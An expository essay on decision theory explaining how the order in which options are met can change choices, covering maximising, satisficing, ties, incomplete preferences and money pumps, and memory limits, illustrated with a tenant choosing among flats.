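# Order effects in choice, and whether maximising prevents them

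## What it means to maximise, and what it means for order to matter

An order effect is a change of choice that comes only from rearranging the options or the considerations that bear on them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study these effects partly because the textbook account of rational choice does not allow for them. In that account, a person ranks a set of options and takes the best, and a set is the same whatever order its members are listed in. In practice, people tend to encounter options one after another, and it is an open question how far taking the best prevents order effects.

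Suppose a tenant views three flats on one Saturday: first a cheap, rather dark one in Mill Lane, then a light one with a balcony in Park Road, and finally a small, noisy one in Station Street. She rents the flat in Park Road. She might have rented the one in Mill Lane instead if the agent had shown her the same flats in reverse order, if he had quoted the same rents by the week instead of by the month, or if a fourth flat that she would never want had come on the market that morning.

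A *menu* is the set of available options, in no particular order. A *list* is the same options in the order in which the chooser meets them. Three flats, taken together, form one menu but can be arranged into six lists. A *choice rule* assigns one option to every menu, or to every list, that the chooser might face. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define it for menus, as most economists do. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, define it for lists, and note that a list need not be written down. When a researcher is deciding where to submit a paper, the journals form a list because they come to mind in some order, even without a catalogue.

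If the tenant changes her mind when the agent reverses the viewings, that is an order effect, because the menu and descriptions are the same and only the list has changed. If she changes her mind when he quotes weekly rents, that is a *framing effect*, where the choice changes because the same options are described differently or the preference is asked for in a different way. If she rents the fourth flat, she has found something she likes better. There is a *menu effect* only if adding that flat changes how she chooses between two of the others, so that she now takes Mill Lane over Park Road.

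Framing can change what people choose even when the options provably stay the same. Osborne and Rubinstein put two gambles to about 4,000 people online, mostly students. Both gave a 90 per cent chance of nothing. Roulette A added a 6 per cent chance of winning $45, a 1 per cent chance of winning $30 and a 3 per cent chance of losing $15. Roulette B added a 7 per cent chance of winning $45, a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 and a 2 per cent chance of losing $15. About 51 per cent chose A. A second question offered the same gambles under new names, with one outcome of each split into two colours. In this layout, B's counterpart was at least as good as A's on every colour and better on two, and 93 per cent chose it. Only 7 per cent chose the gamble that about half had chosen under the first description. The result fits Tversky and Kahneman's claim in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*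 that people respect principles such as rejecting an option that is worse in some cases and better in none when it is clear that they apply, and often violate them otherwise.

Some authors use "frame" more broadly. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define a frame as any observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. This includes the order of names on a ballot and the option a retailer marks as the default. On that usage every order effect is a framing effect. The narrower usage is more convenient for studying what order does by itself, but their definition is a useful reminder that relevant information is not a frame. If the agent always shows his best flat first, the tenant can learn something from the order and may be right to act on it.

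### Rankings and their conditions

A person *prefers* one option to another if she judges it better, and is *indifferent* between them if she judges them equally good. A preference ranking combines these judgements, and it must meet three conditions for theorists to use it as they want.

- *Completeness*: of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. It fails for someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).
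- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It fails for a tenant who prefers Mill Lane to Park Road for the rent, Park Road to Station Street for the light, and Station Street to Mill Lane for the commute.
- *Strictness*: no two different options are equally good. It fails for anyone who finds two cups of coffee equally good when they differ by one grain of sugar.

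The tenant in the second example has *cyclic preferences*, the clearest way for transitivity to fail. The coffee drinker has a *tie*, because she has compared the cups and finds them equally good. The pyramids and the panda are *incomparable* for the person who is stuck, because to her neither loss is worse, yet they are not equally bad. The first and third examples can look alike to an observer, since in both the person may shrug when asked which she prefers.

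A *maximiser* chooses an option that no other available option beats in his or her ranking. When the ranking is complete, transitive and strict and the menu is finite, exactly one option meets this condition. The ranking need not be sensible. Osborne and Rubinstein note that a person who always picks whatever causes her the most pain is rational in this sense. A maximiser also need not consult a ranking consciously, as long as her choices can be described as if she did.

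### A test for maximising

That "as if" still restricts behaviour, because some patterns of choice fit no strict ranking. With three flats, there are four menus with more than one option: the full set and the three pairs. A choice rule picks one flat from each menu, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible rules. Only six of them match a strict ranking, one for each way of ordering the three flats.

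Unlike the other eighteen, the six satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that removing an unchosen option leaves the choice unchanged. If the tenant takes Park Road out of three, she must still take Park Road when Station Street drops out. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state the general result that a rule which picks a single option from every menu fits a ranking if and only if it meets this condition.

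If the tenant maximises a strict ranking, her choices satisfy independence, because the flat she picks from a menu beats everything else on it and so still beats everything that remains when other flats are removed. Conversely, if we assume only that her choices satisfy independence, we can build a ranking from them. The flat she chooses from all those in town goes first, the flat she chooses from the rest goes second, and so on until none are left. If the highest-ranked flat on a menu is, say, the fifth, then she chose it when every flat from the fifth downwards was available. The menu is part of that larger set, so by independence she chooses the fifth flat from the menu too. The same argument applies to any menu, so her choices always follow the ranking.

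The result assumes that the best option is *unique*. If the chosen option need only be *a* best one, Osborne and Rubinstein observe that every choice rule counts as maximising, because one can always suppose that the person is indifferent between all the options.

Rubinstein and Salant point out that the order of decisions can matter when choices violate independence. Suppose a person takes *a* from the menu {a, b, c} but *b* from {a, b}. If she is offered all three together, she takes *a*. If she first has to accept or reject *c*, and rejects it, she then chooses between *a* and *b* and takes *b*. A strict maximiser avoids this. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a single-valued choice rule maximises a strict ranking exactly when it is path independent, meaning that choosing from parts of a menu and then among the winners always gives the same result as choosing from the whole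 menu. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (2026) restates the theorem and adds that choices from pairs are enough to fix the ranking.

### Simon's satisficer

The usual contrast to the maximiser comes from the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon thought the classical theory required too much of anyone facing a complicated decision. They would need a complete ordering of outcomes, knowledge of what each action would lead to, and the computing power to combine the two. He saw no evidence that people do this. He instead described a person with an aspiration level, a line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory, who examines options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one. In his example, a homeowner who regards $15,000 as acceptable receives offers one at a time and sells to the first bidder who offers at least that much.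 Simon called this "satisficing" in a 1956 paper.

In Simon's account, the aspiration level falls as the search goes badly, so an option eventually passes even if none was good enough at first. Rubinstein and Salant use a simpler rule that is easier to reason with and has become standard. Their *satisficer* takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is.

Suppose the tenant rates Park Road 9 out of 10, Mill Lane 7 and Station Street 4. The table shows what she rents if she maximises, if she satisfices with a threshold of 6, and if she satisfices with a threshold of 10, which no flat reaches.

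| Order of viewing | Maximiser | Satisficer, threshold 6 | Satisficer, threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane, Park Road, Station Street | Park Road | Mill Lane | Station Street |
| Station Street, Park Road, Mill Lane | Park Road | Park Road | Mill Lane |

With the threshold at 6, a good enough flat gains by moving towards the front of the list. This advantage for early options is called a *primacy effect*. With the threshold at 10, the last option has the advantage, which is called a *recency effect*. The same rule can produce either effect, depending on how demanding the tenant is. People can also show both effects for reasons unrelated to satisficing, such as looking at early options more attentively or remembering late ones more vividly.

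The satisficer shows order effects but no menu effects. If the viewing order is fixed and only the available flats vary, her choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by writing down the ranking she appears to follow, which puts satisfactory options first, in the order she meets them, and then unsatisfactory ones in reverse order. An observer who always saw the tenant with the threshold of 6 start in Mill Lane would conclude that she was a maximiser who liked Mill Lane best. Only a change in the order would reveal the mistake.

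### A rule of choice and a type of person

Psychologists also use "maximiser" for a kind of personality. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, proposed that people differ in whether they aim for the best or for good enough, and built a questionnaire to measure the difference. They started with 33 statements about maximising and cut them to 17, then to 13. They collected answers from 1,747 people, including students, nurses, passengers at a train station and people waiting for jury duty, who rated each statement from 1 to 7. The final 13 include statements about having high standards, channel-surfing while trying to watch one programme, and finding it hard to shop for a friend.

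A high score makes someone a *self-described maximiser*, but she need not be a maximiser in the first sense. None of the 13 items checks whether her preferences are complete or free of cycles, or whether her choices stay the same when an option she did not want is removed. Psychologists have also questioned the scale. *Are maximizers really unhappy?* objects that many of its items stray from the definition of maximising as pursuit of the best option. By 2016 there were 11 published measures, and Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, tried to clarify the concept by separating the goal of choosing the best from the strategy of searching through many alternatives. They now count regret and difficulty in deciding as causes or results of maximising rather than parts of it. Their version of the trait still concerns what a person wants and how hard she looks,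 so evidence is needed to show whether people with high scores are less prone to order effects.

### The simple case for immunity

A maximiser in the first sense chooses the same option however the list is arranged. Rearranging a list doesn't change which options are on it, and the best option depends only on which options are there and on the ranking. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016), a study of how a shop might arrange products for buyers with different choice rules, treats this as obvious.

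The argument is valid, but a chooser can be immune to order effects without maximising. A tenant who always rents the flat with the middle rent, or the lower of the two middle rents when the number of flats is even, will choose the same flat whatever order she views them in. She is not maximising, however, because adding a cheap fourth flat to three others can switch her choice from one of the original three to another. This is a menu effect, which the satisficer does not show. Rubinstein and Salant show that a rule for choosing from lists amounts to maximising a strict ranking if and only if neither order nor the removal of unchosen options affects the choice.

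The argument also assumes that the tenant sees every flat. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser who can consider only a limited number of options and takes the best of those that come first. If our tenant has time for only two viewings and Park Road is third, she misses it, however carefully she ranks the other two.

The flats also have to stay available until she has seen them all. In Simon's example, a house seller must answer each bid before the next arrives. Simon worked out that if the seller knows the probabilities and wants the highest expected price, he should each day accept any bid above what he could expect to get by waiting. Suppose this figure is $16,000 and two bids are on their way, one of $17,000 and one of $20,000. He will accept whichever arrives first, so the order of the bids determines his sale price even though no other policy would give him a higher expected price.

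Rubinstein and Salant consider a chooser who ranks options together with their positions, so that Park Road viewed first and Park Road viewed last count as different things. Such a person maximises and still chooses a different flat when the order changes. The immunity argument therefore requires a ranking of the flats alone that stays the same during the viewings. The ranking would change if the first flat of the day became the standard against which she judged the rest, or if she learned how much she minds a dark kitchen only by walking through Mill Lane.

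She must also be able to apply the ranking, which requires at least remembering the best flat so far. The ranking has to be strict, with no ties. If Park Road and Mill Lane tie for first place, both are best whatever the order of viewing, and she can't use the ranking to choose between them.

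## How ties, gaps and attachment to a favourite let order back in

When flats tie for first place, the order of viewing can determine which one the tenant rents. Rubinstein and Salant asked how much order can affect a person's choices while those choices stay consistent in other ways. They took two conditions that economists place on choices from menus and rewrote them for lists.

### Consistent choices from a list

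D(L) is the option a person chooses from the list L. *Partition independence* holds if she can split any list L at any point into L₁ followed by L₂, choose an option from each part, then choose between those two in their original order, and still end up with D(L). In symbols, D(L₁, L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)). A tenant who meets this condition will rent the same flat whether she views all the flats on one day or picks one on Saturday and one on Sunday and then decides between the two.

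The list version of independence of irrelevant alternatives holds if D(L) stays the same when we remove an option she did not choose and keep the others in the same order.

The two conditions are equivalent. Suppose the tenant's choices satisfy list independence, and she takes a flat in the second half of a long list. If we remove the whole first half, she still takes that flat, so it is her choice from the second half alone. If we instead keep only that flat and the one she would choose from the first half alone, she takes the same flat again, so her choice from the full list is also her choice between the two halves' winners.

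For the other direction, suppose her choices satisfy partition independence, she takes Mill Lane, and someone else then rents a flat further down the list that she had rejected. If the original list is cut just before the rejected flat, Mill Lane must win the first part, or it could not have won overall. If the list is cut just after the rejected flat, Mill Lane must beat the winner of the later part. Removing the rejected flat leaves only that first part followed by that later part, so by partition independence she still takes Mill Lane. The same argument works with the order reversed if the rejected flat came before Mill Lane.

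Rubinstein and Salant's main theorem describes every rule that meets these conditions. The person has a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. She takes the best option on the list, and if several tie for best, she takes either the first of them or the last. That choice between first and last can vary across levels of the ranking, but not within a level. An employer who grades applicants follows such a rule if, among those with the top grade, she always hires the one she interviewed first, or always the one she interviewed last.

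The proof builds the ranking from the tenant's choices between pairs of flats, each pair shown in both orders. If she takes *a* over *b* both times, *a* ranks as better. If she takes whichever comes first, or whichever comes last, the two rank as tied. The ranking must also be transitive. If *a* is better than *b*, and *b* is better than *c*, she takes *a* from the list (a, b, c), because she prefers *b* among the last two and *a* to *b*. She still takes *a* when *b* is removed, leaving (a, c). The same argument from (c, b, a) shows that she takes *a* from (c, a), so *a* is better than *c*. Similar steps show that first-come ties are transitive, that last-come ties are transitive, and that a flat better than one of two tied flats is better than the other.

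A level can't mix the two kinds of tie. Suppose *a* and *b* had a first-come tie, and *b* and *c* a last-come tie. If *a* and *c* had a first-come tie, *b* and *c* would have one too. If *a* and *c* had a last-come tie, so would *a* and *b*. If either *a* or *c* were better than the other, it would also be better than *b*, with which it ties. So no relation between *a* and *c* is possible. When she chooses an option from a long list, she would still choose it if only one other option were left, whichever one that is. So nothing on the list beats it, and if it has equals, it must be the first or the last among them.

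Three flats can be arranged into six lists of two and six lists of three, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁶ = 46,656 possible rules for choosing one flat from each list. Only 20 satisfy the conditions. Six of those are the strict rankings. The other 14 each contain a tie, and under them the choice depends on the order of the list.

### How finely a person ranks

Among the rules that meet the conditions, only those without ties are fully immune to order. A tie low in the ranking doesn't affect the choice while something better is on the list, so a tenant who can't separate the two worst flats will seldom have to choose between them. She could also settle ties by something other than the order of the list, such as taking the flat whose street comes first in the alphabet. She would then choose as if she had a strict ranking, even if she still thought some of the flats equally good.

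The satisficer is one of the 14. Her ranking has two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and she breaks ties in favour of the first option on the upper level and the last option on the lower. A strict maximiser facing 20 flats has 20 levels. An employer who grades from A to E has five, and if she adds pluses and minuses, she becomes more nearly immune to order effects without changing her method. So maximising and satisficing differ partly in how finely a person ranks the options.

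The two-level description is only partial, because the levels describe what the satisficer chooses and not what she thinks. The tenant with a threshold of 6 rates Park Road 9 and Mill Lane 7, yet chooses as if they tied. Salant and Rubinstein warn against interpreting ties like this one as indifference. A planner who cared about the tenant and could set the order would show her the better flats first, which would be pointless if she found them equally good. The description also leaves out what she saves by not viewing the remaining flats once one has met her threshold.

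When the tie is real, it is hard to see order-dependence as a fault in the chooser, because no other flat was better than the one she took and she has nothing to regret. Landlords may still object. If everyone settles ties by taking the first flat, the landlord at the top of the list gains tenants for no good reason, and an agent who earns more from Mill Lane has a motive to show it first.

It is also too easy to explain a change of mind as a tie. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that researchers who treated every inconsistency this way would find indifference almost everywhere. Still, real ties do seem to be common. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) reports an experiment in which about a quarter of 308 people chose consistently with a ranking through all 75 decisions, and about half of those people had at least one tie.

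An observer who can't see the order may make the opposite mistake and infer a preference where there is a tie. Suppose a tenant likes three flats equally and takes the first she sees, and the agent shows them half the time in the order *a*, *b*, *c* and half the time in reverse. When only two are available, she takes each of them half the time. When all three are available, she never takes *b*. Rubinstein and Salant use this case to show that tied options can be equally likely to be chosen from a pair but not from a larger set.

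Breaking ties by tossing a coin can still let order affect the choice, depending on when the listener tosses it. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, considers a listener choosing among two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite, who is equally likely to take either recording from any pair. She compares the two Beethovens first, then compares the winner with the Debussy, so each Beethoven has a one in four chance and the Debussy has one in two. That is sensible when the Beethovens are near-duplicates, but the arithmetic would be the same for three unrelated recordings, and the last one would have twice the chance of either of the others. To give all of them an equal chance, the listener would have to let the second recording replace the first with probability one half, the third replace the survivor with probability one third, and so on, which requires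 counting the recordings as she goes.

### Plott's path independence

Partition independence is adapted from path independence, the condition for menus. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied rules that may select several options from a finite set, partly with collective decisions in mind. Path independence requires that choosing from the whole set give the same result as choosing from each part, pooling the selected options, and choosing again: C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)), where C(A) is the set of options selected from A.

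Path independence rules out taking whichever tied option comes first, because the parts of a menu have no order. Partition independence is more permissive, because it lets the tenant divide her list but not reorder it. Where she pauses then doesn't affect her choice, but what she saw before the pause still can.

When a rule can select several options, path independence no longer guarantees that the choices come from a ranking. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, and who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. The rule that records everything he might take selects {x, z} from the full menu and both options from every pair. It gives the same result however the menu is divided, so it is path independent. But no ranking explains it, because *y* is never beaten in a pair and yet is not selected from all three.

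Path independence matters in practice to firms that hire several people at once. Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) note that without it, the contracts a firm selects can depend on the order in which it reviews them, so the firm may regret rejecting some offers and suffer from favouritism. They cite a 1981 result by Aizerman and Malishevski that splits path independence into two requirements. Removing a rejected contract must leave the selection unchanged, and a selected contract must still be selected when other contracts are removed from the pool. A theatre that wants a singer and a pianist together or not at all fails the second requirement. It would hire nobody if it reviewed the singers in the morning and the pianists in the afternoon, and rejected anyone who had no partner yet.

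### A bonus for the current favourite

A tenant who meets partition independence can work through any list by *successive choice*. She keeps a current favourite, compares it with each new flat in turn, and rents the one left at the end. But she can use successive choice and still fail partition independence if her comparisons are biased towards either the current favourite or the new flat.

Rubinstein and Salant describe a chooser who adds a bonus to the value of whatever she currently favours, so a new option replaces it only if it is worth more by a margin larger than the bonus. Suppose one flat is worth 2 to her, another is worth 3, and the bonus is 1.5. If she sees the flat worth 2 first, she keeps it, because the other would have to be worth more than 3.5 to replace it. She keeps the flat worth 3 if she sees that one first. The order therefore determines her choice, even though she has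 a complete, strict ranking and compares every flat on the list.

From this pair alone, her choice looks the same as that of someone who breaks ties in favour of the first flat, but adding a third flat, worth 1, reveals the difference. From the list (1, 2, 3), she keeps the 1 when she sees the 2, because 2 is less than 2.5, the first flat's worth plus the bonus. She then switches to the 3. Without the 1, the list is (2, 3) again and she takes the 2, which now gets the bonus because it is her favourite when the 3 arrives. Removing a flat she did not choose has therefore changed her choice, which by the theorem cannot happen to anyone who merely breaks ties by position. Salant and Rubinstein use the same numbers for a person who gives the bonus to a default option. She keeps 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 when the lower is the default, but never takes 1 when all three are available.

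However long the list, this bias can't leave her further from the best flat than the size of the bonus, 1.5. She only replaces her favourite with something more valuable, so its value never falls. When the best flat arrives, she either takes it or already holds one worth at most 1.5 less. If giving up a favourite has a real cost, such as a lost deposit, the bonus may be correct, and keeping the flat worth 2 is then the better decision.

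A bonus for the newcomer can do more harm than one for the current favourite. If the tenant adds 1.5 to the value of each new flat, the list (3, 2, 1) leads her to swap the 3 for the 2 and then the 2 for the 1, and a longer list could leave her with a flat that is worse still. *A theory of iterative choice in lists* (2014) covers both tendencies. It gives conditions for identifying when someone's choices come from comparing each new option with the survivor so far, and when that procedure favours early or late options.

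### Options she cannot compare

Suppose the tenant is choosing between the flat in Mill Lane, close to her work, and a flat on the coast, close to her mother. She finds them incomparable. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from a tie by whether making one option slightly better or worse creates a preference. If the flats were tied, taking £100 off the agent's fee for Mill Lane would make her prefer it. If there is a gap, she still prefers neither flat after the discount.

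Failing to respond to a small improvement in a rival flat does not by itself show that a tenant has a gap in her preferences, because the tenant with the bonus would also fail to respond, and she has no gap. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which conditions of rationality must hold for such reasoning to reveal incompleteness. They add that the arguments need not show any obstacle to choosing rationally.

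A-plus is Mill Lane with no fee, A is Mill Lane with a £100 fee, and B is the coastal flat. She prefers A-plus to A but cannot compare B with either. She has reserved A-plus when the agent offers to exchange it for B. B is not worse than A-plus, so the swap is consistent with her preferences, and she accepts. The next day he offers A in exchange for B. A is not worse than B, and she accepts again. She now has the flat she started with and owes £100.

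A tie could not have led to this, because if A and B were equally good, A-plus would be better than B and she would have refused the first swap. She would also have avoided the mistake if she had looked at the whole menu and seen that A-plus beats A, instead of comparing each offer only with what she held at the time. So order does more damage with a gap than with a tie, because it can lead her to an option that is worse than another on the list.

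Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless someone offers them an unambiguous improvement. This works on an ordinary list, in that no flat on the list beats the one she ends up with. Each swap is an improvement, so a flat that beat her final one would also have beaten the one she held when she saw it, and she would have taken it then. But the order effect remains, because she keeps whichever of A-plus and B she sees first.

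That pattern looks like attachment to a favourite, although she gives the favourite no bonus. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, points out that if economists explain such attachment by letting preferences change with what people own, they can no longer judge whether a decision makes someone better or worse off. Incomplete preferences explain the attachment without assuming that preferences change. The two accounts predict different choices when someone who holds A can exchange it for A-plus. The tenant with a gap accepts, while one with a bonus worth more than £100 keeps A.

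The remedy fails when later offers depend on earlier decisions. Suppose she holds A, and the agent will offer A-plus only to someone who has moved to B. She refuses B because it is not better than A, so she never gets the cheaper deal. A comment on *Why not subagents* makes this objection to the same rule, which John Wentworth proposed in *Why subagents?*.

### Remembering what she turned down

On another reply, the tenant may accept B but must never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. She has given up A-plus, so she refuses A and ends with B and no loss. Gustafsson rejects this because A-plus is gone by the time the agent offers A, and he regards its loss as a sunk cost. In his view, she should consider only the options she can still have, and she has no preference between A and B. He thinks her mistake was the first swap, which risked leaving her with A and could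 not lead to anything better than A-plus.

Such caution would stop the simple chain of swaps, but Gustafsson builds a longer sequence in which caution costs her money. Suppose she again has Mill Lane with no fee, and the agent tells her he will make up to four offers: Mill Lane with a £100 fee, Mill Lane with a £200 fee, the coastal flat with no fee, and the coastal flat with a £100 fee. He stops as soon as she accepts one, and if she refuses them all, she keeps what she has. She decides what to do by reasoning backwards from the last offer.

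- At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse, because she can't compare the coastal flat with Mill Lane even when it carries a fee.
- At the third, refusing could therefore leave her with the coastal flat and a fee, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the coastal flat without one. She would accept.
- At the second, she would in effect be choosing between Mill Lane with a £200 fee and the coastal flat with none. She might do either.
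- At the first, refusing could cost her £200 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Mill Lane with a £100 fee. She accepts, and pays £100 for a flat that she already had.

Gustafsson's conclusion that rationality requires complete preferences depends on his assumption that past refusals don't count. If the tenant follows the rule about options she has turned down, she knows she would not take the coastal flat with a fee after refusing it without one, or pay £200 for Mill Lane after refusing to pay £100. Refusing the first offer then leads either to the coastal flat with no fee or to Mill Lane with no fee, so she has no reason to accept it. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that arguments of this type are not theorems and rely on an assumption that is probably false.

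The sunk-cost objection seems weaker than it first looks, because the tenant need not treat the lost A-plus as a reason to prefer B to A. She has no preference between them, so she must choose some other way, and a rule that guards against paying for nothing is at least as good as any other. To defend his assumption, Gustafsson would need to show that she may not use such a rule, and it is hard to see why she may not.

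A tenant who follows the rule still has a gap in her ranking, even though, once she has given up A-plus for B, she turns down A as reliably as someone who ranks B above it. If the agent had started her with B and never mentioned A-plus, she might have exchanged B for A. So although the rule protects people from loss, two people with the same gap can still end up acting on different rankings because they heard the offers in a different order.

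It also requires them to remember more. A tenant with a strict ranking needs to remember only the best flat so far. If her ranking has gaps, she must remember every flat she has turned down, except those worse than another she turned down.

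## Why ignoring order takes memory

Remembering the best flat so far is harder than it sounds, because it could be almost any flat in town, and what the tenant should do at the next viewing depends on which one it is. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, built a model that measures how much a person must keep track of to follow a choice rule. He showed that following a rule immune to order effects always requires keeping track of at least as much as maximising does.

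### Counting states

In Salant's model, the chooser reads a list one option at a time. At any moment she is in one of a limited number of *states*, and her state is all she remembers of the options she has read. When she reads the next option, she either stops and chooses or continues, possibly in a new state. If she reaches the end of the list, she must choose. She can always take the option in front of her, but she can go back to an earlier one only if her state tells her which it was. Computer scientists call a machine that works this way a finite automaton.

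The *state complexity* of a choice rule is the smallest number of states with which someone can follow it on every list. We can also find this number by comparing the histories the tenant might have seen while still undecided. Two histories can share a state if she would make the same choice after either one, whatever comes next. Otherwise she needs a separate state for each.

Suppose there are four flats, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to her, and she satisfices by accepting a 3 or a 4. She needs only one state, "nothing good enough yet", because she takes a flat when she sees it and doesn't have to remember earlier ones. Salant also proves the converse, that every rule with a single state is a satisficing rule. With one state she can never go back to an earlier flat, so her rule is just a list of the flats that make her stop.

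If she maximises, she needs three states.

| Her state | She sees 1 | She sees 2 | She sees 3 | She sees 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing better than 1 so far | Stay | Move to "2 is best" | Move to "3 is best" | Stop, take 4 |
| 2 is best | Stay | Stay | Move to "3 is best" | Stop, take 4 |
| 3 is best | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stop, take 4 |

When the list ends, she takes the better of the flat she remembers and the one in front of her. She needs no state for the 4 because she stops there, and no separate state for the 1 because any later flat is at least as good, so she never has to go back to it.

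She can't do this with fewer states. Suppose she were in the same state after starting with the 2 as after starting with the 3, and the next and last flat were the 1. She would have to go back to the earlier flat without knowing which it was. The same reasoning applies to any number of options, so maximising over *n* options takes *n* − 1 states.

The tenant who gives her current favourite a bonus of 1.5 can save a state. In Salant's version, the four flats are worth 0, 2, 3 and 4. If she sees the flat worth 3 before the flat worth 2, she can take it immediately, because even the flat worth 4 would not displace it. If she sees the flat worth 2 first, she ignores the flat worth 3 and waits for the flat worth 4. She only has to remember whether she has seen the flat worth 2, which takes two states.

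With 20 flats, a maximiser needs 19 states. She still remembers only one flat at a time, and five binary digits would be enough to record which. Salant's measure counts the different ways she must be ready to respond to the next flat, so it is a good guide to effort only if people find that variety tiring.

The tenant can reduce how much she has to remember. If she already has a flat she could keep, she can ignore every flat worse than that one, which leaves fewer to tell apart. She could also view flats in order of rent. If she likes them better as the rent rises up to some point and less beyond it, she can stop at the first flat past that point and compare it with the best one before it.

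### Rules that ignore order

Salant's first theorem shows that a rule needs at least *n* − 1 states, the number needed for maximising, if it picks the same option from every pair whichever comes first. The theorem also shows that a rule that ignores order on every list needs more than *n* − 1 states unless it maximises a ranking.

The proof of the first part is short and relies on Salant allowing an option to appear twice on a list, as a flat might if two agents advertise it. Suppose the tenant's choice between any two flats doesn't depend on which she sees first.

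- There is at most one flat at which she stops if it comes first. If there were two, *x* and *y*, she would take *x* from the list (*x*, *y*) and *y* from (*y*, *x*).
- Any two flats at which she doesn't stop must leave her in different states. Suppose *a* and *b* left her in the same state, and she takes *a* when the two are on offer. Then in that state, if *b* comes next and is the last flat, she takes *a*. But the list (*b*, *b*) brings her to the same state with *b* in front of her, so she would take *a*, which is not on the list. If she prefers *b*, the list (*a*, *a*) causes the same problem.

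So every flat, with at most one exception, needs a state of its own.

It follows that anyone with fewer than *n* − 1 states has at least one pair of options from which she takes whichever comes first, or whichever comes last. Salant suggests this as an explanation for order effects in practice, such as travel agents' tendency to book flights near the top of the screen, since they may be using the order to save effort. The theorem doesn't show how much the affected pair matters, though. A tenant with two states for the four flats can maximise perfectly except between the 1 and the 2, where she takes whichever she saw last. This affects her choice only when nothing better is available.

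The second part of the theorem implies that the tenant who always rents the flat with the middle rent has to keep track of more than a maximiser does. The difference can be large even with few options. If she always takes the second-best of the four flats, or the only one if there is just one, she needs ten states, while a maximiser needs three. She needs one state for having seen nothing, four for having seen a single flat, and five for the possible best two so far. There are six such pairs, but one needs no state because she can stop once she has seen the 4 and the 3.

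A chooser with exactly *n* − 1 states who ignores order can record only the option she would take if the list ended now. She keeps no record of the options she has rejected, so removing them can't change her choice, and her choices therefore fit a ranking. A rule that depends on the rest of the menu needs more states to record it, so maximising requires the fewest states of any rule that ignores order.

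### The best rule for a small memory

A person with few memory states must accept some order effects, but she can still choose among the rules she is able to follow. Salant asked which of these rules would serve her best on average. He assumed that each new option is drawn with the same probabilities whatever came before, and that the list has a fixed chance of ending after each option.

The four flats are again equally likely to come next, and each viewing has a one in two chance of being the last. If the tenant has one state and accepts a 3 or a 4, she expects the same value, V, from continuing as from a new list. Half the time the next flat is a 3 or a 4, worth 3.5 on average. A quarter of the time it is a 1 or a 2 and the list ends, leaving her with a flat worth 1.5 on average. In the remaining quarter she continues and expects V again. So V = ½ × 3.5 + ¼ × 1.5 + ¼ × V, which gives V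 ≈ 2.83. As with Simon's house seller, her threshold is the value of continuing, so she is right to accept a 3 and reject a 2.

If she has a second state, she does best to use it to remember the 3. She then walks past a 3 in the hope of a 4 and goes back to the 3 if no 4 appears, which raises her expected value to 2.90. A full maximiser, with three states, gets 2.92, so the third state adds very little in this small example.

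Salant's second theorem describes the best rule for any limited number of states K. The chooser picks out K − 1 *pivotal* options, which she remembers if she sees them. She takes the first option above a threshold and forgets any non-pivotal options she passes over. When she sees a pivotal option, she raises her threshold because she now has something to fall back on. If she later sees a better pivotal option, she remembers that one instead and raises her threshold again. If the list ends before she has stopped, she takes the better of the remembered option and the last one.

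To see how order matters under such a rule, suppose the tenant has two states and one pivot, a flat worth 5. Her threshold is 7 until she sees that flat and 8 afterwards.

| Order of viewing | What happens | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 3 | She forgets the 6, remembers the 5, and prefers it to the 3 at the end | 5 |
| 5, 3, 6 | She remembers the 5, forgets the 3, and prefers the 6 at the end | 6 |
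| 8, 9 | The 8 is above 7, so she stops | 8 |
| 9, 8 | The 9 is above 7, so she stops | 9 |

She takes neither the best flat on the first list, the 6, nor the last one, the 3. She would have gone back to the 6 if she had remembered every flat, and ended up with the 3 if she had remembered none.

The last two lists show a primacy effect. Of two flats above the threshold, she takes the one she sees first, and since the threshold can only rise, an early position is an advantage in general. The first two lists show a recency effect. The 6 is below both thresholds, so she passes over it in the middle of a list, but at the end she compares it directly with the 5 and takes it.

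Extra options can also hurt her. Given the list (8, 6), she takes the 8 straight away. If a 5 comes first, making the list (5, 8, 6), her threshold is already 8 when she reaches the flat worth 8. That flat isn't above the threshold, so she rejects it and ends up with the 6. This is a menu effect, which the ordinary satisficer never shows. Salant compares it to *choice overload*, in which people do worse when they have more options.

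The tenant in the table could be using a rule that gives her as good a flat on average as any rule with so few states. But by the first theorem, her choices still depend on order whenever K is less than *n* − 1. So maximising in her choice of rule can keep a person from maximising in her choice of flat. Salant obtains the same kind of rule if the tenant wants to limit her worst-case shortfall from the best option, rather than get the best flat on average.

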